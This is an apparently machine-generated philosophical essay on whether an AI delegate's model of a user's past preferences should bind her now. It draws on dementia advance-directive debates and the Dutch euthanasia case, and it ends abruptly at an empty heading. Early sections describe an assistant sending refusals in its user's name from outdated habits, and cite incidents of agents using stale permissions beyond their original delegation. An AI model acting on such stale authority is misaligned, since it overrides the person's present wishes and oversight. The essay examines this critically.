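# Precedent autonomy and AI delegates: whether a model of a person's past should bind the person now

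## Earlier wishes, present wishes and the AI delegate

An AI delegate is a system that uses a model of a particular person to decide, answer or act for them. Suppose a woman called Ines has one that answers her messages. Its developer trained it on two years of her replies. For most of that time she turned down evening invitations, because she had a demanding job and liked to be home by seven. Lately she has begun to want company. She has not told anyone, and the assistant still declines dinner invitations in her name, politely and in her usual phrasing, including some she never sees.

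Bioethicists have argued since at least the 1980s over a similar but much graver conflict. A patient writes down, while competent, how doctors should treat her if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia and seems to want something else, and her carers must decide whether to follow the earlier wish or the present one. Much of the vocabulary for describing Ines's problem comes from that dispute, but her situation differs from the patient's in ways that change the answer.

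### How a delegate comes to hold a past self

*Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI agents that deliberate for people in their absence, defines a digital twin as a model conditioned on someone's data to reproduce what they might say or do. Developers can condition the model by fine-tuning it, storing a profile, or retrieving old conversations, and a single product may combine all three.

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on one person's text, which adjusts its weights so that it answers more like her. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe a medical proposal to predict a patient's treatment wishes with a model that would learn from her e-mails, blog posts, social media and health records. Wishes the person forms after training ends do not affect the weights until someone trains the model again.

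Even before that date the fit can lag, because it pools old behaviour with new. The standard model that AI researchers use to infer preferences from choices makes this easy to see. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out, the probability that a person makes a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where U is her utility (how much she wants each outcome), E takes the expected value, and β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Now suppose that Ines received one invitation a week for 104 weeks and answered them all herself, refusing the first 96 and accepting the last 8. If U stays fixed over the whole period, the best fit makes β times the difference in utility between staying in and going out equal to ln 12, about 2.5. The chance that she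 refuses the next invitation then comes out at 96/104, or 92 per cent, although she has not refused one for two months. The eight acceptances enter the fit as noise. A model that gave recent weeks more weight would do better, but someone has to build that in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual approach to alignment assumes static preferences, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person even means once hers have changed.

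A stored profile, or memory, is a written list of facts about the user ("prefers quiet evenings") that the software gives the model with each request. It is easier to correct than a set of weights because Ines could read an entry and delete it. Until she or the software deletes it, the entry has the same influence after 700 days as it had on the first day.

With retrieval, the system keeps the old conversations and searches them for passages that resemble the new message. For a dinner invitation, it finds earlier exchanges about dinner invitations, mostly refusals. The passage that would explain the change may not mention dinner. Ines may have remarked in March, for example, that her flatmate had moved out. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants with long conversation histories, found that retrieval and memory tools did not fix such errors, because the conversation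 that contains the life event never names the new preference.

Updating the model faster is only a partial remedy, because a model that followed every recent message would drop a settled commitment after one bad evening. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for long-lived personal agents, lists keeping a user model "stable yet updateable" as a core open problem. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls a closely related difficulty the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can keep to the values its user started with or recalibrate to what she values now, and either policy goes wrong unless there is some way to tell a lapse from a real change in her values.

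The harm an outdated model does depends on what it has the power to do. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes a twin's authority from its autonomy, which is whether it acts without being asked. If Ines's assistant had autonomy but little authority, it would draft refusals and leave her to send them. With plenty of both, it would send them itself, declining a dinner before she had heard of it.

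The delegate's authority can go out of date even when its model of the person is accurate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from a corpus of incidents, describes permissions that remain available after the original conditions have changed, without anyone renewing or narrowing them. Of the 44 incidents of this kind, 28 involved the more autonomous agents, which used old access and authority for activities beyond the original delegation. Ines may have let her delegate handle her invitations during one overloaded spring and never meant the arrangement to outlast it. In that case, even a delegate with a perfect model of her tastes would be acting on authority that she would not give now.

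### Then-self, now-self and precedent autonomy

The then-self and the now-self are the same human being in the past and in the present. Writers on dementia name them separately because their wishes conflict. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* describes the problem as a choice between the wishes that the then-self wrote down and the apparent interests of the person with dementia. Some philosophers hold that the now-self is a new person, whom others should protect even from the earlier person's instructions. Using the labels does not commit anyone to that view, which would be absurd for Ines because she remembers why she used to stay at home and could explain it.

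An advance directive is a statement someone makes while competent about how others should treat her after she loses the capacity to decide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, some directives only name the person who will decide, while others, often called living wills, give instructions about treatment.

Such instructions can fail even when their author meant them seriously. Margot Bentley, a nurse in British Columbia, had often seen patients linger with Alzheimer's disease, and in 1991 she wrote a directive asking for "no nourishment or liquids" if she developed an incurable illness. *New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025), a paper on voluntarily stopping eating and drinking, recounts what happened when she developed Alzheimer's herself. Her nursing home kept her alive for years by spoon-feeding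 her, while her daughters pleaded with the home and the courts to end the feeding. The directive had not mentioned feeding by hand or covered what carers should do if she went on opening her mouth and swallowing.

Precedent autonomy is the authority that some philosophers think a competent person's earlier decision, such as Bentley's directive, has over how others treat her later, when she can no longer decide or no longer holds the wish. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, contrasts it with contemporary autonomy, the right to have one's present decisions respected. He defends precedent autonomy only if the person actually made a decision with circumstances like the present ones in view, and did not change her mind while she was still in charge of her own life. It is not enough that a choice would fit her former habits and patterns of life. Other philosophers reject precedent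 autonomy outright; *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy applies only to a person's present desires.

Dworkin's requirement of an actual decision is already a problem for delegates, because behavioural records consist mostly of habits and patterns of life.

### The order of standards for deciding for someone else

Medical ethics ranks the grounds on which others may settle a patient's treatment. In the version that Funer and Hempeler give, the order is:

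1. The person's own competent choice, made now.
2. Wishes that she expressed earlier, while competent, in a directive or in conversations about her future care.
3. Substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would decide if she were able, on the evidence of her values, past choices and remarks.
4. Best interest, which means deciding by what would be good for her, usually with a "reasonable person" as the guide.

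Each ground applies only where the ones above it give no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the ranking to the priority of autonomy over beneficence. It reasons that if doctors must defer to a patient's own decision while she can make one, they should stay as close to it as possible once she can't. The entry treats directives as an aid to substituted judgment. Funer and Hempeler separate the two because writing a directive is itself a decision, unlike reconstructing someone's likely choice.

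Hospitals often have to rely on the lower grounds. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked decision-making capacity when key decisions fell due. The user of a delegate is in a different position. Ines is able to decide about dinner, and on this ordering her answer, once she gives it, settles the matter. Dworkin takes the same view of a much harder case. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a formal refusal of blood transfusions, meant to hold even if he later asks for one. Later, dying but still competent, the man pleads for blood. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it, because the plea is a fresh exercise of the man's autonomy.

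Ines's assistant is closest to using substituted judgment, because it infers what she would say from her old choices. In medicine, the excuse for this method is that the patient cannot speak. Ines can, so her assistant's only excuse is that asking takes up her attention, which she admittedly wanted an assistant to spare her.

One might reply that a delegate is a representative, and that representatives act without constant instruction. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers an assistant much like Ines's, which sends e-mails and arranges meetings for its user. It argues that a system that acts as a representative must be faithful to the person, and that this may require calibration, so that the right causal relationship holds between the user's traits and the system's. Ines's traits did shape her assistant's behaviour, but they were the traits she had when she wrote the messages.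 A causal test must therefore specify when the user had the relevant traits if it is to distinguish a faithful delegate from an outdated one.

### Reflective and unreflective wishes

The medical ordering relies heavily on competence and gives less guidance on which of a competent person's wishes deserve more weight. For that, it also matters whether a preference is reflective, meaning the person has considered and endorses it, or unreflective, meaning it is an impulse or a habit. A preference of either kind can be old or new.

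| | Reflective | Unreflective |
|---|---|---|
| **Older wish** | After a bout of exhaustion, Ines thinks it over and writes a rule for her assistant: no engagements on the night before an early shift. | For two years Ines types "sorry, staying in tonight" without giving it much thought. |
| **Present wish** | Ines concludes that she has been lonely and decides to see friends twice a week. | At 11pm Ines tells the assistant to accept a party on the night before an early shift. |

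Disputes about dementia typically set an older reflective wish against a present unreflective one. Bentley had nursed people with the disease and thought about what she wanted; two decades later she swallowed what carers put in her mouth. (Whether "unreflective" is fair to patients in earlier stages is itself in dispute, since some philosophers hold that a person with moderate Alzheimer's disease can still value things, such as her ties to her family.)

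An AI delegate can also face an earlier wish that conflicts with a present one. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, imagines a finance chief who instructs an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5 per cent before accepting it, then at 11pm tells it to push one through anyway. The agent logs the conflict and asks the executive to resolve it, rather than complying or refusing. Schrage argues that the earlier rule has authority because of the conditions under which the executive wrote it, including deliberation, explicit commitment and distance from the temptation. That seems a sensible account of what makes a wish reflective, but the working paper offers no experiment showing that such an agent would improve decisions. An executive who overrides a rule late at night may also know something about the vendor that the rule does not account for.

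The present wish can also be the more considered one. Once Ines has thought about her loneliness, her old refusals are the habit, and the reasons for following a dementia directive become reasons for following her present wish. If she had written her early-shift rule carefully and later dropped it just as carefully, she would simply have changed her mind. Sometimes an old habit conflicts with a new whim. Neither has much authority then, so little is lost if the delegate does what the user asks.

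Today's systems do not reliably tell these situations apart. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's account of Schrage's argument, most AI systems currently favor whoever is typing the prompt. A delegate that acts unprompted has the opposite bias because it has only the record to use. The same account warns against treating every conflict as one between a wise long-term self and a foolish short-term one, since generosity and discipline, or speed and deliberation, can both be legitimate aims. The record may also contain identical wording for a refusal that Ines weighed for an hour and one that she typed on the stairs.

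### Three questions to ask of an earlier wish

An earlier wish may have been a decision or only evidence of one. Bentley made a decision and signed it. Ines turned down dinners one at a time and never adopted a policy about them, so her record supports a prediction and perhaps nothing stronger. If she had written her rule about early shifts, that would have been a decision.

Nobody could usefully have asked Bentley what she wanted in her last years, but asking Ines takes one message. *Habermolt* relies on a weaker safeguard, in which the agent acts while the person is absent and she can later inspect and correct what it said. That may be enough while a deliberation is still running, but it helps less when the agent's decision concerned a dinner that has already taken place.

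Ines may now want company because her flatmate left, because she has reconsidered how she lives, or because she is in an unusual mood this week. Lang argues that an adviser needs both a theory of how values change and reliable signs for telling a lapse from a revision, and a log of messages supplies neither. In dementia, people disagree even about how to describe the change. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* reports the argument that the disease only removes patients' preferences and values and does not give them new ones. If that is right, a patient's contentment is not evidence that she has revised her earlier view, though it may still be a reason to treat her kindly in ways that suit her now.

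## Margo: a contented dementia patient and her earlier directive

Philosophers who disagree about precedent autonomy often test their views on the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, writes that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no obvious order and did not seem to remember people's names. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, adds that she listened to the same songs over and over. Firlik had not expected such a life to be good, but he came to describe her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known.

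The details so far are reported, but Ronald Dworkin invented the directive when he discussed the case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asks readers to suppose that Margo, years earlier and while competent, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now falls ill with something doctors could cure, and the question is whether they should let her die.

Nobody knows what the real Margo would have wanted, and the invented Margo gives no reasons for her directive. She might have dreaded years of fear and confusion, hated the thought of dependence, or wanted to spare her family. Eric Vogelstein's *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* gives such reasons to an imaginary patient called Jane. Jane was proud and powerful, prized her intellect and independence, and often told her family and friends that she would rather die than live on as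 someone who had "withered away". She now has severe dementia, enjoys games and television, and shows no trace of her old values. She also has a bacterial infection that will kill her without antibiotics, which she refused in her directive.

### Two accounts of why autonomy matters

Dworkin thinks doctors should follow Margo's directive, and that her autonomy and her best interests both support doing so. He had made the argument from autonomy in the 1986 paper that introduced the contrast between precedent and contemporary autonomy. He starts by asking why anyone should respect a choice that looks bad for the person who makes it.

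One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people generally know their own interests better than others do. Outsiders who think they know better are usually wrong, so leaving people alone as a general rule does more good than interfering case by case. If this were the only reason to respect autonomy, a person with serious dementia would have no claim to it, because she no longer judges her interests better than her doctors do. Her old directive would also carry little weight, because when she wrote it she was guessing about circumstances she had never been in, where her preferences would almost certainly be different.

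Dworkin rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they know best what is good for them. He argues that we also respect choices people think are bad for themselves. We let people smoke, though many smokers believe they would be better off if they stopped. We also let someone refuse a treatment he needs so that a person with greater need can have it.

Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy lets each person shape her life according to a coherent sense of her character, convictions and interests. The capacity to do so is what matters, and society protects it even in people who mostly waste it. This capacity is general, so someone who cannot manage complicated business affairs may still see how a decision about where to live fits into her life as a whole. It must also last. In Dworkin's view, a patient whose lucid spells bring contradictory wishes does not have it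 "periodically", because giving structure to a life takes longer than a lucid spell. A mildly demented person whose choices are fairly stable and continuous with her former character keeps it.

Dworkin thinks Margo has lost this capacity, so respect for her autonomy does not require following her present wishes. That alone does not show that her past decision binds anyone. To argue that it does, he changes the example of the Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood and then asks for it. In the new version, the accident that makes the transfusion necessary also deranges the man, and he demands blood in that state. His doctors are sure that he will regain his sanity and be appalled if they have given it to him.

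Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate this man's autonomy. Although the man wants the blood, doctors who withhold it are deferring to his earlier decision, which he lacks the capacity to revoke. Dworkin's argument does not depend on the man's predicted regret, because he thinks doctors should give blood to a man in his right mind who pleaded for it, even if they were certain he would regret it the next day.

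For Dworkin, then, a competent decision stands until the person changes her mind while still in charge of her life (what counts as changing it becomes a practical problem in the Dutch euthanasia case). He admits that this has "austere" consequences, even for a patient who begs to live. Doctors may find themselves unable to refuse her, and may have good reasons for giving in, but he thinks those reasons conflict with her autonomy.

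### Critical and experiential interests

*Life's Dominion* goes further and denies that letting Margo die is bad for her. Its argument divides a person's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are in things we do because we like the experience of doing them. Critical interests are in things that make a life genuinely better, such as achieving something, knowing things or keeping up a valuable relationship. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, points out that critical interests have both an objective and a subjective side. A person can be mistaken about what is worth having in her life, but nothing improves her life in this sense unless she endorses its value at some level.

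As Carter and Franklin-Hall present it, the argument runs as follows:

1. To act in someone's best interests is to act on her critical interests, which concern her life as a whole.
2. What her critical interests are depends partly on her own convictions about what makes her life good.
3. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests.
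4. She still has critical interests, because her years with dementia are part of the life they concern.
5. Her carers should therefore go by the last opinion she held, which is in the directive.

The first step looks weakest because it gives Margo's enjoyment no weight against her critical interests. Vogelstein asks what would follow if honouring a directive meant a year of unrelenting agony before death. At some level of pain, nearly everyone would say that the experience outweighs the critical interest. Franklin-Hall finds it implausible that the smallest gain in critical interests matters more than avoiding intense and prolonged pain. If the two kinds of interest must be weighed against each other, pleasure might count as well as pain, and Margo has a lot of pleasure. Vogelstein adds that if dying is in Jane's best interests, she is better off dead, which is hard to believe of a woman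 who looks forward to her television programmes.

He also observes that several well-known theories of well-being leave no room for critical interests. According to hedonism, for example, only pleasure and pain count. These theories are themselves controversial, so they show that the premise is controversial but hardly that it is false. Still, Dworkin's argument from best interest works only if critical interests exist and outweigh years of contentment. His argument from autonomy requires neither, and seems stronger to me.

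### What the earlier Margo could not know

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, has raised several objections to Dworkin. One, Carter reports, is that before her illness Margo did not know how it feels to live with dementia or what therapies would be available once she had it.

On the evidentiary view this would be close to decisive, as Dworkin's own remarks about guessing concede. On the integrity view he has an answer. The directive is a judgment about the kind of life its author wants to have led, and she can make that judgment without predicting how she will feel. The answer works for Jane, whose horror of "withering away" never depended on expecting to be miserable. It works much less well for someone who refused treatment because she expected terror and turned out to be cheerful. Franklin-Hall, who thinks former values can matter, would discount a value judgment that rests on a wrong prediction,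 including an overly gloomy one. (A patient may also come to judge her life by new standards after her condition changes, which researchers call response shift.)

Much therefore depends on the reasons behind a directive. Carter imagines that Margo had refused resuscitation for two reasons. She did not want to live with dementia any longer than necessary, and she did not want to undergo a violent procedure that would probably fail if she was frail. Her contentment undermines only the first reason, so Carter would honour the refusal. Dworkin doesn't say why his Margo refuses, so her reasons can't be separated in this way.

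Dresser also holds that an incompetent patient's interests depend on her present capacities. In a passage Franklin-Hall quotes, she calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Franklin-Hall gives the example of Mr Amato, a man with Alzheimer's who walks half-undressed around his care home. Mr Amato doesn't mind, but his children know that he used to think privacy essential to living with dignity. Franklin-Hall thinks he may still have an interest in staying clothed. He compares this to a case in which someone tries to harm a dementia patient by destroying the manuscript of her last book, which she no longer remembers. If destroying it would harm her, then a person can still have an interest in something after losing the ability to care about it.

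The manuscript case only partly supports Dworkin. Keeping Mr Amato dressed and the manuscript safe deprives the patients of almost nothing, while following Margo's directive would deprive her of everything she now enjoys. Franklin-Hall chose everyday cases because he thinks matters of life and death distort the analysis, and he does not claim to settle what doctors should do with a directive like hers.

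### Whether the directive binds the same person

Another objection, which Vogelstein traces to Dresser among others, is that Margo's directive concerns somebody else. On some theories, a person continues to exist only while memory and personality give her enough psychological continuity with her earlier self. If dementia has destroyed that continuity, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and her choice cannot bind the patient, who is a different person.

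Dworkin writes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia, but he holds that it does, even in the most serious cases. Sergeant opposes Dworkin on directives but agrees that identity survives. A person has a life history and a place among other people, and both continue when her memory fails. Sergeant thinks the real issue is how Margo's character and values have changed, not whether she is someone new.

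The objection also conflicts with how people plan for dementia. They put money aside for their own care, and Dworkin points out that this prudential concern makes sense only if the later patient is the same person. If she were not, the earlier Margo's insurance would have been a gift to someone else. The objection would not cover every case either. Franklin-Hall notes that some patients have lost a particular value but kept enough memory and personality that nobody could plausibly call them new people.

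Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* offers a way to treat the authority of past values as a matter of degree. A time-relative interest is one that a person has at a particular time, and its strength depends partly on how closely she is connected psychologically to herself at the time she would receive the good. Franklin-Hall observes that past values could still count on this approach, but would count less as the person's connection to her past self weakens.

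The discount gives Margo's old refusal less weight, because so little connects her to the woman who signed it. It also reduces her stake in living on, because she will remember so little of today when she paints next month. McMahan's appeal to the good of the whole life can then decide the case in favour of the directive. Margo spent decades living by her own values, and a contented last few years that she would have deplored may add little to that life, or spoil its end. But doctors would be leaving Margo to die as she is now, and she would lose all she has left for the sake of a life story she can't follow. How much that matters depends on whether the shape of a life can be good for someone regardless of how she experiences it, which is the disagreement about critical interests again.

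### Patients who can still value things

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's framework but rejects his account of dementia patients. She disputes his claim that they can no longer generate critical interests and questions his premise about their autonomy.

Jaworska's evidence comes from people with Alzheimer's disease. Sergeant recounts her example of a woman who no longer retained anything new, got lost on the way to the bathroom and did not know what day it was, but still wanted to volunteer as a research subject because she believed she should "help her fellow man". Jaworska calls this valuing, as distinct from merely desiring. According to Carter's summary, a person who values something thinks she is right to do so, ties it to her sense of her own worth, and regards it as important whether or not she will experience the result. She doesn't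 need a view of her life as a whole to do this. On Jaworska's account, a patient who values things still has a claim to autonomy, even if she needs others to work out how to act on her values, and carers should turn to her former values only once she has lost the ability to value. Franklin-Hall reports that Jaworska later lowered the threshold further, to the ability to care about something in a sustained way.

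In Carter's reconstruction, Dworkin can reply that these values are not genuinely the patient's own. If someone on a powerful hallucinogen announced convictions that clashed with everything he had stood for, nobody would hold him to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, so a value that first appears with the disease may express the patient's character no better than those convictions expressed his.

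Carter thinks this reply depends on an ideal of lifelong coherence that few people meet. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but no longer believes this. Competent people can also abandon their ideals altogether, as Parfit's Russian nobleman does. A defender of Dworkin could loosen the ideal and count a life as coherent if one can trace how each set of values grew out of the last. But then Margo's life is coherent too, since her contentment is the latest development in it. This is a difficulty for Dworkin. In his 1986 paper he says only that "perhaps" a radical break with a person's previous values shows that she has lost the capacity for autonomy, and his reply to Jaworska needs a firmer claim.

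It is less clear whether Jaworska's argument covers Margo. The research volunteer gave a reason that she took to be correct, whereas Carter and Sergeant describe Margo as cheerful and say she kept returning to the same activities. Sergeant takes this as a sign that she values them, but a person can return daily to something she merely enjoys. For this reason, Vogelstein gives Jane severe dementia, so that she has no competent wish either way. Jaworska's case is strongest for patients in the middle stages, who do seem to keep more authority than Dworkin allows.

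*Advance decisions in dementia* defends a present right on a different basis, proposing that patients with dementia qualify for some contemporary autonomy because it gives them a "sense of liberty". It also proposes that even the integrity view does not need precedent autonomy. A patient can feel the difference between choosing and being overridden even if she cannot plan her life. The sense of liberty supports letting Margo paint when she likes, but it is harder to see how it settles a decision about antibiotics that she does not understand.

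### Losing a value and changing one's mind

More recently, Karin Jongsma has argued, in Sergeant's account, that it matters whether a patient chose to give up her earlier values or lost them. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and find other things to value. A person with dementia does not choose what she forgets, so Jongsma thinks the patient's remaining values should not take priority over the ones she expressed before.

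Sergeant replies that people get most of their values from parents, schooling and chance meetings rather than by choice, and that we respect those values because people affirm them now. He tests Jongsma's distinction on Carl, a teacher who nursed his grandmother through dementia and was hurt when she stopped recognising him. Carl tells his doctor he wants no life-extending care if he ever reaches that stage. A car crash later erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wish, Carl says that recognising his family no longer seems relevant to his care. His doctor should clearly accept the new preference, even though Carl did not choose to forget.

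The example shows that an unchosen change can count, but it doesn't refute a narrower version of Jongsma's idea. Franklin-Hall proposes that a former value keeps its authority unless the person is answerable for having dropped it, meaning that she can still understand and appreciate why she held it. It would then make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She need not remember the old value. Someone with total amnesia but otherwise intact faculties can reconsider her old reasons once somebody tells her what they were, and Carl does much the same after the crash.

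Sergeant also imagines a second Carl, who has Alzheimer's instead of a head injury. This Carl has forgotten his grandmother's illness and enjoys the birdsong and his newspaper. "Things are simpler now," he says, and he has learned to enjoy what is left. Sergeant thinks Carl's present values should prevail here too. Under Franklin-Hall's test, the answer depends on whether Carl can still understand what he once feared. If he can't, the disease has removed his earlier value without his revising it.

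Franklin-Hall's approach has the advantage of treating values one at a time. On Jaworska's account, a patient's present outlook has sole authority for as long as she can value or care about anything. Franklin-Hall shows how odd this can be with the example of Ms Bell, who used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family. At eighty-five she no longer cares about this and happily gives them to neighbours. Jaworska's account implies that her old value then has no bearing on her interests, because she still cares about other things. By eighty-eight she can no longer care about anything, and the old value counts again. It makes more sense to say that it mattered throughout, or that it never did.

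If it mattered throughout, someone has to weigh it against her present pleasure in giving. The practical difference between Sergeant and Franklin-Hall is smaller than it looks. Sergeant would have a relative or other substitute decision-maker work out what the patient would want now, if she could express it. Franklin-Hall would also look after her present concerns, and add any old ones she never gave up.

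### Desires that nobody holds any more

Vogelstein goes further than Jaworska, arguing that respect for autonomy covers only a person's current desires, and only if she holds them competently and has no stronger desire that outweighs them. Jane has lost the desires behind her directive and has no competent ones about treatment, so on his view the decision about her treatment depends on her well-being rather than her autonomy.

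Vogelstein supports this with the story of Jim, who orders a blue car because blue represents to him all that is good and holy. Before the dealer paints it, a rare illness destroys Jim's colour vision, his memories of colour and his concept of blue. The dealer calls Jim's wife to ask whether to go ahead. Jim no longer has any wish that the choice of paint could satisfy or frustrate. Vogelstein thinks that Jim's wife does not violate his autonomy by picking another colour, and that the same holds for Jane.

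Jim's story is a reply to John Davis's defence of precedent autonomy. Davis suggests that former desires seem irrelevant only because a new desire has normally replaced them. Jim has no new desire in place of his old one, yet the old one still doesn't seem to bind his wife.

Dworkin's side has a good answer to the story as it stands. Jim never decided what should happen if he lost the concept of blue, and Dworkin grants authority only to decisions that took the later circumstances into account. Vogelstein anticipates this answer with a version in which Jim foresees his illness and says beforehand that he wants a blue car regardless. He doubts that this change would shift intuitions towards blue, and argues that we should distrust them if it did, because we want others to follow our own directives. He adds that whether a former desire counts towards autonomy should not depend on what the desire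 was for.

Dworkin denies the assumption behind that last point. On the integrity view, autonomy protects a person's control over her own life, and deciding what is to happen after she loses that control is a different kind of act from wanting something. But Jim's car is a poor test of this view, because most people find it hard to see the colour of a car as settling the character of a life.

Vogelstein's objection to Dworkin's example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness is stronger. He points out that we keep our desires while we sleep, even though they are inactive, and argues that the same is true of a man who is deranged for an afternoon. The man's objection to blood never went away, so doctors who withhold the transfusion are respecting a desire he still has. Dworkin had rejected this explanation because the man actively wants the blood. But people often want something while keeping a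 deeper objection to it, and the prompt return of the man's faith when he recovers is good evidence that he had kept his objection. The example therefore gives little support to precedent autonomy in permanent dementia, where the old desire will not return. For Margo, Dworkin has to rely on the integrity view itself and on the idea that a person who cannot decide how her life ends lacks control over part of it.

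### Which preference is authentic

Carter proposes to replace both autonomy and best interest with a single question about which of the patient's preferences are authentic. The standard comes from the philosopher John Christman. Roughly, a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Christman requires a capacity for adequate reflection, which Margo lacks, but he allows the reflection to be hypothetical. From this, Carter concludes that someone else may do it for her.

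The result depends on which Margo the decision-maker imagines reflecting. Margo as she was before the illness would presumably reject her present life. Carter argues that we should instead imagine the present Margo with an added ability to reflect, because the earlier Margo did not know what living with dementia is like. The present Margo is steadily happy, so with that ability she would probably disown the directive.

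A critic may object that if Margo could reflect on her whole life, she might also recover her old concerns about it. Carter concedes that this is conceivable but sets it aside because the real Margo will never regain that ability and shows no sign of such concerns. The imagined reflection then adds very little to the argument, because her contentment alone settles the question. This is close to Dresser's starting position.

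Franklin-Hall instead imagines the person as she was just before her impairment, watching her later self and sympathising with what that self cares about. She knows she is about to take that self's place, and we ask what she would want. This answers much of Carter's complaint about ignorance, but she still judges by her earlier values. A woman like Jane might watch her later self laughing at a card game and relent, or she might not. Both methods are meant to establish what Margo would authentically want, but they can give opposite answers, so appealing to authenticity does not settle which of her two selves to follow.

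Carter's standard is more useful where the patient has shown no change. Suppose someone refused a treatment because it would probably leave her doubly incontinent, which she thought an intolerable indignity. Carter would not assume that dementia has removed this value. Her carers should follow the refusal unless something suggests she no longer holds the value, such as episodes of incontinence that did not seem to bother her.

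### From a directive to a behavioural record

On the integrity view, Margo's directive has authority because it was a competent person's decision about how her own life should go. Dworkin invented that decision as part of his hypothetical version of the case.

Dworkin also discusses patients who left no decision. In a 1980 Massachusetts case, a patient's family persuaded a judge to end his treatment by arguing that he had been a vigorous man who loved physical activity, which he could no longer manage. Dworkin thinks this is wrongly described as respect for the man's autonomy. For Dworkin, the point of autonomy is to let a person build a life by his own judgment, and it doesn't entitle others to choose the life they find most consistent with his character. Evidence of his tastes may help to show what is good for him, but then it supports an argument about his best interests.

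The behavioural record an AI delegate relies on is mostly evidence of that sort. A model that turns Ines's separate refusals of dinner into a policy uses better statistical methods than the vigorous man's family did, but it does roughly the same thing.

Some records do contain real decisions. A written rule from Ines about the nights before early shifts would come much closer to a directive, and training that treats it as one more example of her behaviour would lose the fact that it was a decision. Ines also chose to use a delegate, but agreeing to let software answer invitations is much less than agreeing to be governed by her old habits.

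The evidentiary view would give the delegate a stronger case. If Ines's choices mattered only as evidence of what is good for her, a long record might sometimes be better evidence than what she says tonight, and one could argue that a sufficiently accurate model is a better guide than she is. Dworkin's example of smokers counts against that argument, since we let them decide even when they agree that they are deciding badly. Ines, unlike Margo, is also still in charge of her life. On Dworkin's account, she can revoke even a carefully written rule by changing her mind, so the integrity view gives her assistant no grounds for holding her to it.

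## The Dutch euthanasia case: a directive carried out against resistance

On 22 April 2016, in a nursing home in The Hague, the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease. She acted on a directive the woman had written while competent. Unlike Margo's directive, this one was real, and almost everyone involved in the woman's care thought she was suffering unbearably. But when Arends raised the subject of dying, the woman never clearly asked for it, and she sat up during the fatal injection.

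### The directive and its two readings

Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the patient Mrs Cornel, an invented name. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her with the disease in 2012, she wrote that she never wanted to live in such a place. She asked to receive euthanasia while she was "still passably conscious and no longer able to remain at home" with her husband.

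In January 2015 she updated the directive. She now wanted euthanasia "when I deem the time is right", and a new closing sentence referred to euthanasia "at my request". Her family doctor considered her competent both times.

The new wording has two possible meanings. Mrs Cornel may have expected to ask for euthanasia herself when the time came, so that the directive only announced a later request. Or she may have meant it to replace that request if she could no longer make one. Wijsbek and Nys suggest she changed the wording because a geriatrician had told her that the Royal Dutch Medical Association still required patients to confirm their wish before the procedure. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, thinks her reason remains a mystery. Mrs Cornel had also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request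 "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious".

Towards the end of 2015 she often said at home that she wanted to die, and then began to add "But not now." When her family doctor explained euthanasia to her, she thought it was going too far. When she was reminded that she might have to enter a nursing home, she replied, "All right, maybe then." By January 2016 the doctor had concluded that she could no longer make decisions about euthanasia.

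She entered the nursing home in March, against her will. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband, and she hit and bit staff who intervened in her quarrels with other residents. She told carers about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes. In a conference workshop, Pans (2022) quotes the medical record for 10 March. Mrs Cornel did not recognise the word "dementia" and thought her memory had improved. Asked whether she would rather be dead, she answered that she would if she became ill, but not yet.

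Her answer may mean that she still thought illness would make death preferable but did not know she was ill. She may also have been reporting, accurately, that life felt bearable that day.

Arends consulted the family, the staff and two independent doctors, who all agreed the directive applied. On the morning of the euthanasia she put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, and later injected more. While Arends was giving the drug that induces a coma, Mrs Cornel sat up. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back, while DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that he pushed her down. Arends then injected the rest. In her report she called the movement physical resistance. She later said one could equally call it a shock reaction, and an anaesthetist supported her view that it was a reflex.

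### What Dutch law allows

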